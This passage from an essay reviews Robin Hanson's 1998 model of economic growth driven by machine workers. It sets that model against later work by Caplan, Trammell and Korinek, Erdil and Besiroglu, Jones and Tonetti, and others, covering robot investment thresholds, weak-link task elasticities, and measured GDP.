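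But Caplan's objection is much weaker against the 1998 paper. He also wrote, in a shorter piece on Econlib, that the world economy will never double in a year. Output in Hanson's original model takes 18 months to double, so that claim doesn't contradict it. To rule out an 18-month doubling, Caplan would need to show how much the bottlenecks he names slow growth, and he doesn't estimate this for any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked him in the comments which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year.

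They also disagreed about how much depends on who gets copied. Caplan expected employers to choose docile, robot-like people to copy and to treat the copies as slaves, which would make most of the book's social detail wrong. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias that fast population growth would lower wages and speed up economic growth whatever the ems' personalities. He is surely right about this, because the growth equations do not include personality.

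Property matters more, since humans in the book start out owning everything and retire on their investments. Caplan pointed out that fast ems would live through many generations in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a year would be about 40%. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would follow the age of em, which might last a year or two.

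### Hanson on current AI

Hanson does not expect the next growth mode to begin with a machine that rapidly redesigns itself. In the post on factories, he argues that we can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but perhaps five in all of history have produced a great jump in growth. If machines must be as capable as people before they can improve themselves, factory-made labour will already have transformed the economy by the time self-improvement starts.

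He has also moved his forecast later. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the transition "sometime in the next few centuries", lasting about a decade and leading to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the guests said that such timescales come from extrapolating trends, as Hanson likes to do. The guest, who did not share that view, explained that AI has automated only a very small part of the economy so far, and that projecting this trend forward puts full automation centuries away.

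Hanson's own 1998 model is a good reason to doubt such a projection. In that model, automation can advance slowly for decades and then take over half of all jobs within a few years, so a small share today is compatible with either slow or very fast change later.

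## How later economists use and dispute the result

Two reviews of the economics of advanced AI use Hanson's paper directly. Trammell and Korinek take two ideas from it in the September 2025 revision of their survey. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Hanson's growth rate as an early numerical estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). The rest of the debate concerns assumptions Hanson made, above all that no job can become a hard bottleneck.

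### Robots at a constant price

In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, investors can turn capital either into equipment, which helps workers, or into robots, which replace them:

Y = A (zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment, and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when it becomes robots, so a robot worker costs 1/θ. As the economy grows, wages rise while the return on equipment stays the same. A robot earns what a worker earns, so robots eventually become the better investment. This happens when

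K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If α is .3, a robot that could do everything a worker does would pay for itself today at any price below about $990,000. A $2 million robot would pay for itself only after capital per worker had doubled, which would take 35 years at 2% growth. Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson, and Sasaki in a 2023 paper, with recognizing that this logic applies to machines able to do every task. They conclude that fast growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it.

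Once robots pay, capital supplies labour as well as equipment and no longer runs into diminishing returns. If technology also improves, growth then accelerates without limit. To allow for scarce natural resources, the survey adds a fixed input, which it calls land, and follows Hanson in using the Cobb-Douglas form. Scarce land then slows growth but never stops it, and the steady growth rate is

g = g_A / (1 − ᾱ)

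where g_A is the growth rate of technology and ᾱ is the product share of everything that investors can multiply. If land's share is 5%, automation raises ᾱ from 33% to 95%. With Hanson's 1% growth in technology, output growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year, although robots never get cheaper. In Hanson's own model, growth at constant computer prices reaches only 4.3%, because his product shares leave 23% of production to things that investors can't multiply. Trammell and Korinek have some evidence for the smaller figure. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

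Some later economists are less sure than Hanson that wages will fall. If robots and people are good at slightly different things, plentiful robots raise wages, much as immigrants with different skills raise the total pay of the existing population. Wages fall when robots improve so fast that investors stop buying the equipment that makes people productive. In the equation above, this happens when α times the growth rate of θ (machine productivity) exceeds the growth rate of A (general technology). Hanson's assumptions easily meet this condition. If machines improve by 35% a year and α is .3, general technology would have to grow by more than 10% a year to keep wages from falling, and he assumes 1%.

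### Growth without cheaper hardware

Erdil and Besiroglu give Hanson's growth rate after the transition as 40% a year, but the figure in his paper is 45%, of which cheaper computers account for 41 percentage points. Their own model reaches 30% with no fall in hardware prices and no technological progress. With Hanson's product shares, growth under those conditions would die out, because each round of investment would add less than the one before.

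The difference lies in returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of .7 and capital .3, which add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Once investors can buy labour too, the economy can keep growing just by reinvesting part of what it makes. How fast it grows depends on the saving rate, s, and on the cost of a machine that does one person's work. Growth exceeds 30% a year if that cost is at most

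$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the model produces explosive growth only if the machine costs no more than about $15,000. Dividing the computation a human brain performs, about 10^15 operations a second, by the computation that a dollar of hardware provides gives an estimated cost of about $15,000 too. The model therefore only just reaches explosive growth, and the estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain. Growth in the model is inversely proportional to the cost raised to the power 0.7, so if the machine needed ten times as much computation, growth would be only about 6% a year.

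Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth falls only slightly when they spread the effect of each investment over several years. This result supports Hanson's seemingly weak assumption that investment takes effect instantly.

In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments," Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their main reservations is that regulation could prevent it, though they think this would take lasting global coordination. They also doubt that land, energy and physical capital could expand fast enough, and they warn that any such forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

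Davidson's 2021 report gives a reason to expect even faster growth. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, which had more ideas and so raised output again. This loop broke in about 1900, when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines that replace workers would restore it, because higher output could pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas. On this basis, Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% probability of explosive growth this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

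Hanson left this loop out of his main model. Erdil and Besiroglu show that, with the loop included, growth accelerates without limit if two numbers add up to more than one. The first is the share of output that goes to inputs investors can multiply. The second measures how strongly research spending raises productivity, and the best estimate for the United States is about .32. After Hanson's transition the first number is .77, so the total is 1.09. If research responded to investment as it has in the past, growth would never settle at 45%, even under Hanson's cautious assumption about returns to scale.

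### Weak links

The strongest objection to Hanson's numbers is to his assumption that the elasticity of substitution between jobs is exactly one. Aghion, Jones and Jones set it below one in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, so a shortage in any one task can hold back the whole economy, however plentiful the others become.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines do 95% of tasks with unlimited capital. People do the remaining 5%, so each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour as it would if people did everything. With this elasticity, total output is one divided by the sum of each task's weight over its quantity. The automated tasks add nothing to the sum because their quantities are infinite, so output per worker is 1 ÷ (0.05/20) = 400 units, compared with one unit if people did everything. More capital cannot raise output per worker above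 400. In the Cobb-Douglas case there is no ceiling, because output is a product of all the tasks and grows without limit if any of them does.

A 400-fold rise sounds generous, but much of it has already happened. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in American private business in 2023 and that capital earned 42% of its income. These figures make it possible to work out how far output per worker could still rise if machines did 95% of tasks and people got no better at the rest:

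| Elasticity between tasks | Ceiling, compared with people doing everything | Ceiling, compared with 2023 | Years to reach it from 2023 at 45% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 times | 6 times | 4 |
| 0.3 | 72 times | 8.5 times | 5 |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 25 times | 7 |
| 0.75 | 160,000 times | 1,070 times | 15 |
| 1 | none | none | – |

At low elasticities, an economy with a few tasks that still need humans could grow at Hanson's rate for only a few years. In Hanson's own version with exclusively human jobs, those jobs keep a product share of .05 and the economy grows at 31% a year indefinitely.

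Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks has to be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This fall is hard to reconcile with Hanson's models. In the simplest one, computers' share stays constant until machine workers arrive, and in the gradual version it rises as computers take over jobs. The series ends before the recent boom in data centres, which may have changed the trend.

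To estimate the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how many were automated in each period. By this measure, machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This lower bound is very sensitive to the automation rate, and would fall to only 0.1 points if the true rate were half as high.

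They then simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, and reaches 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

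These figures come from a draft of March 2026. By July the elasticity had fallen to 0.2 and the fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical post on the blog Bayesian Investor. Jones and Tonetti released the study as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November. The March draft's list of works that raise the possibility of explosive growth includes Trammell and Korinek, Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, but not Hanson.

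The usual reply to the weak-links argument is that full automation removes the weak links, the tasks that hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti agree, and in their simulations growth explodes once machines take over the last task done by people. The blog post argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks matters little once no essential task needs a person. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, and considers energy a more likely bottleneck than labour.

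This reply defends Hanson's simplest model better than his gradual one. The simplest model starts from machines that can do any job, so weak links between human and machine work don't affect its 45% growth rate. In the gradual model, growth is a steady 16% a year when computers do half of all jobs. With an elasticity below one, that growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at their remaining jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year. Weak links therefore make the last few jobs matter far more than they do in Hanson's account, and the main disagreement is over how soon machines will be able to do them.

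*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. People who expect machines to do most tasks but not all of them should expect moderate growth, while those who expect machines to do everything can accept the same economics and still predict explosive growth.

### Is an acceleration near?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, proposed several tests of whether growth is about to accelerate. If computers were about to take over production, productivity should be growing faster and capital should be receiving a rising share of income. He concluded that an acceleration was not near.

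More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as it would have to if growth were about to accelerate, but the share going to computers fell. AI has had little visible effect on productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

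Slow growth so far is compatible with Hanson's model, but the tests at least check for changes that would appear before growth accelerated. A sustained rise in computers' share of income would be a good sign that the process had started.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is not a forecast. They are responding to recent predictions by people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but their argument applies equally to Hanson. They begin by asking how much richer people could plausibly be in 15 years. Growth of 4.7% a year would double income in that time, and 16.6% would multiply it by ten. Hanson's 45%, compounded continuously,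 would multiply total output by about 850.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, as Hanson's does. They object that explosive growth would in practice require too many things to go right at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on automated goods rather than on personal services or scarce things such as land. Firms would need enough customers to justify investing, a concern Martin Ford also raised. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to cause no major economic damage, and AI would have to make technology advance explosively.

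Hanson's model doesn't need the last condition, because it relies mainly on falling computer prices. The first two conditions are a much bigger problem for it. The model fixes product shares, so people keep spending the same fraction of their income on a product however cheap it becomes. In reality, spending on a product often shrinks once machines make it very cheaply, and the slower parts of the economy then make up a larger share of the total.

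Other economists take fast growth more seriously. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. American growth then reaches 15% a year, the labour share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Charles Jones also helped to write both of the papers on weak links. The findings are compatible, because a rapid wave of automation can raise growth sharply for a few years even if the remaining human tasks later slow it down again. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that surges in growth were easier to produce in GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI investment and automation, than they had expected, and they advocate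 "moderate optimism".

None of these faster-growth studies shows that 45% is likely. The 15% scenario is a third of Hanson's rate and depends on an assumed pace of progress in AI. But 15% within four years is well above what Moll and Imas consider plausible, and they have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

### New goods and measured GDP

Hanson's model leaves out new products as well as new kinds of job. Jones and Tonetti note that when tasks are weak links, adding new ones can reduce output, because each is another task that can limit production. They avoid this problem by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as ploughing with a satellite-guided tractor.

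Trammell argued in 2025 that new goods also make the effect of full automation on measured GDP ambiguous. Statisticians calculate real growth by weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose the output of older goods doubles every year, but these goods are so plentiful that people spend only a tenth of their income on them and the rest on recently invented goods, whose output grows by 3% a year. Measured growth is then 12.7%. If the older goods' share of spending falls to a hundredth, measured growth falls to about 4%, although their output is still doubling every year.

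A new good adds little to this figure when it arrives, because it has no earlier price or quantity to compare with. A drug that cured dementia, for example, would enter the statistics at whatever patients paid for it. But new goods can also raise measured growth. Without them, people might lose interest in buying more of anything. A new product that factories can quickly make in large quantities gives people a reason to keep spending on the fastest-growing part of the economy.

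This makes it harder to compare Hanson's 45% with official statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by the output that statistical agencies measure, and the bet by Moll and Imas also depends on measured GDP. Moll and Imas could therefore win even if machines had taken over most work and their output of old goods were growing at roughly the rate Hanson predicted.
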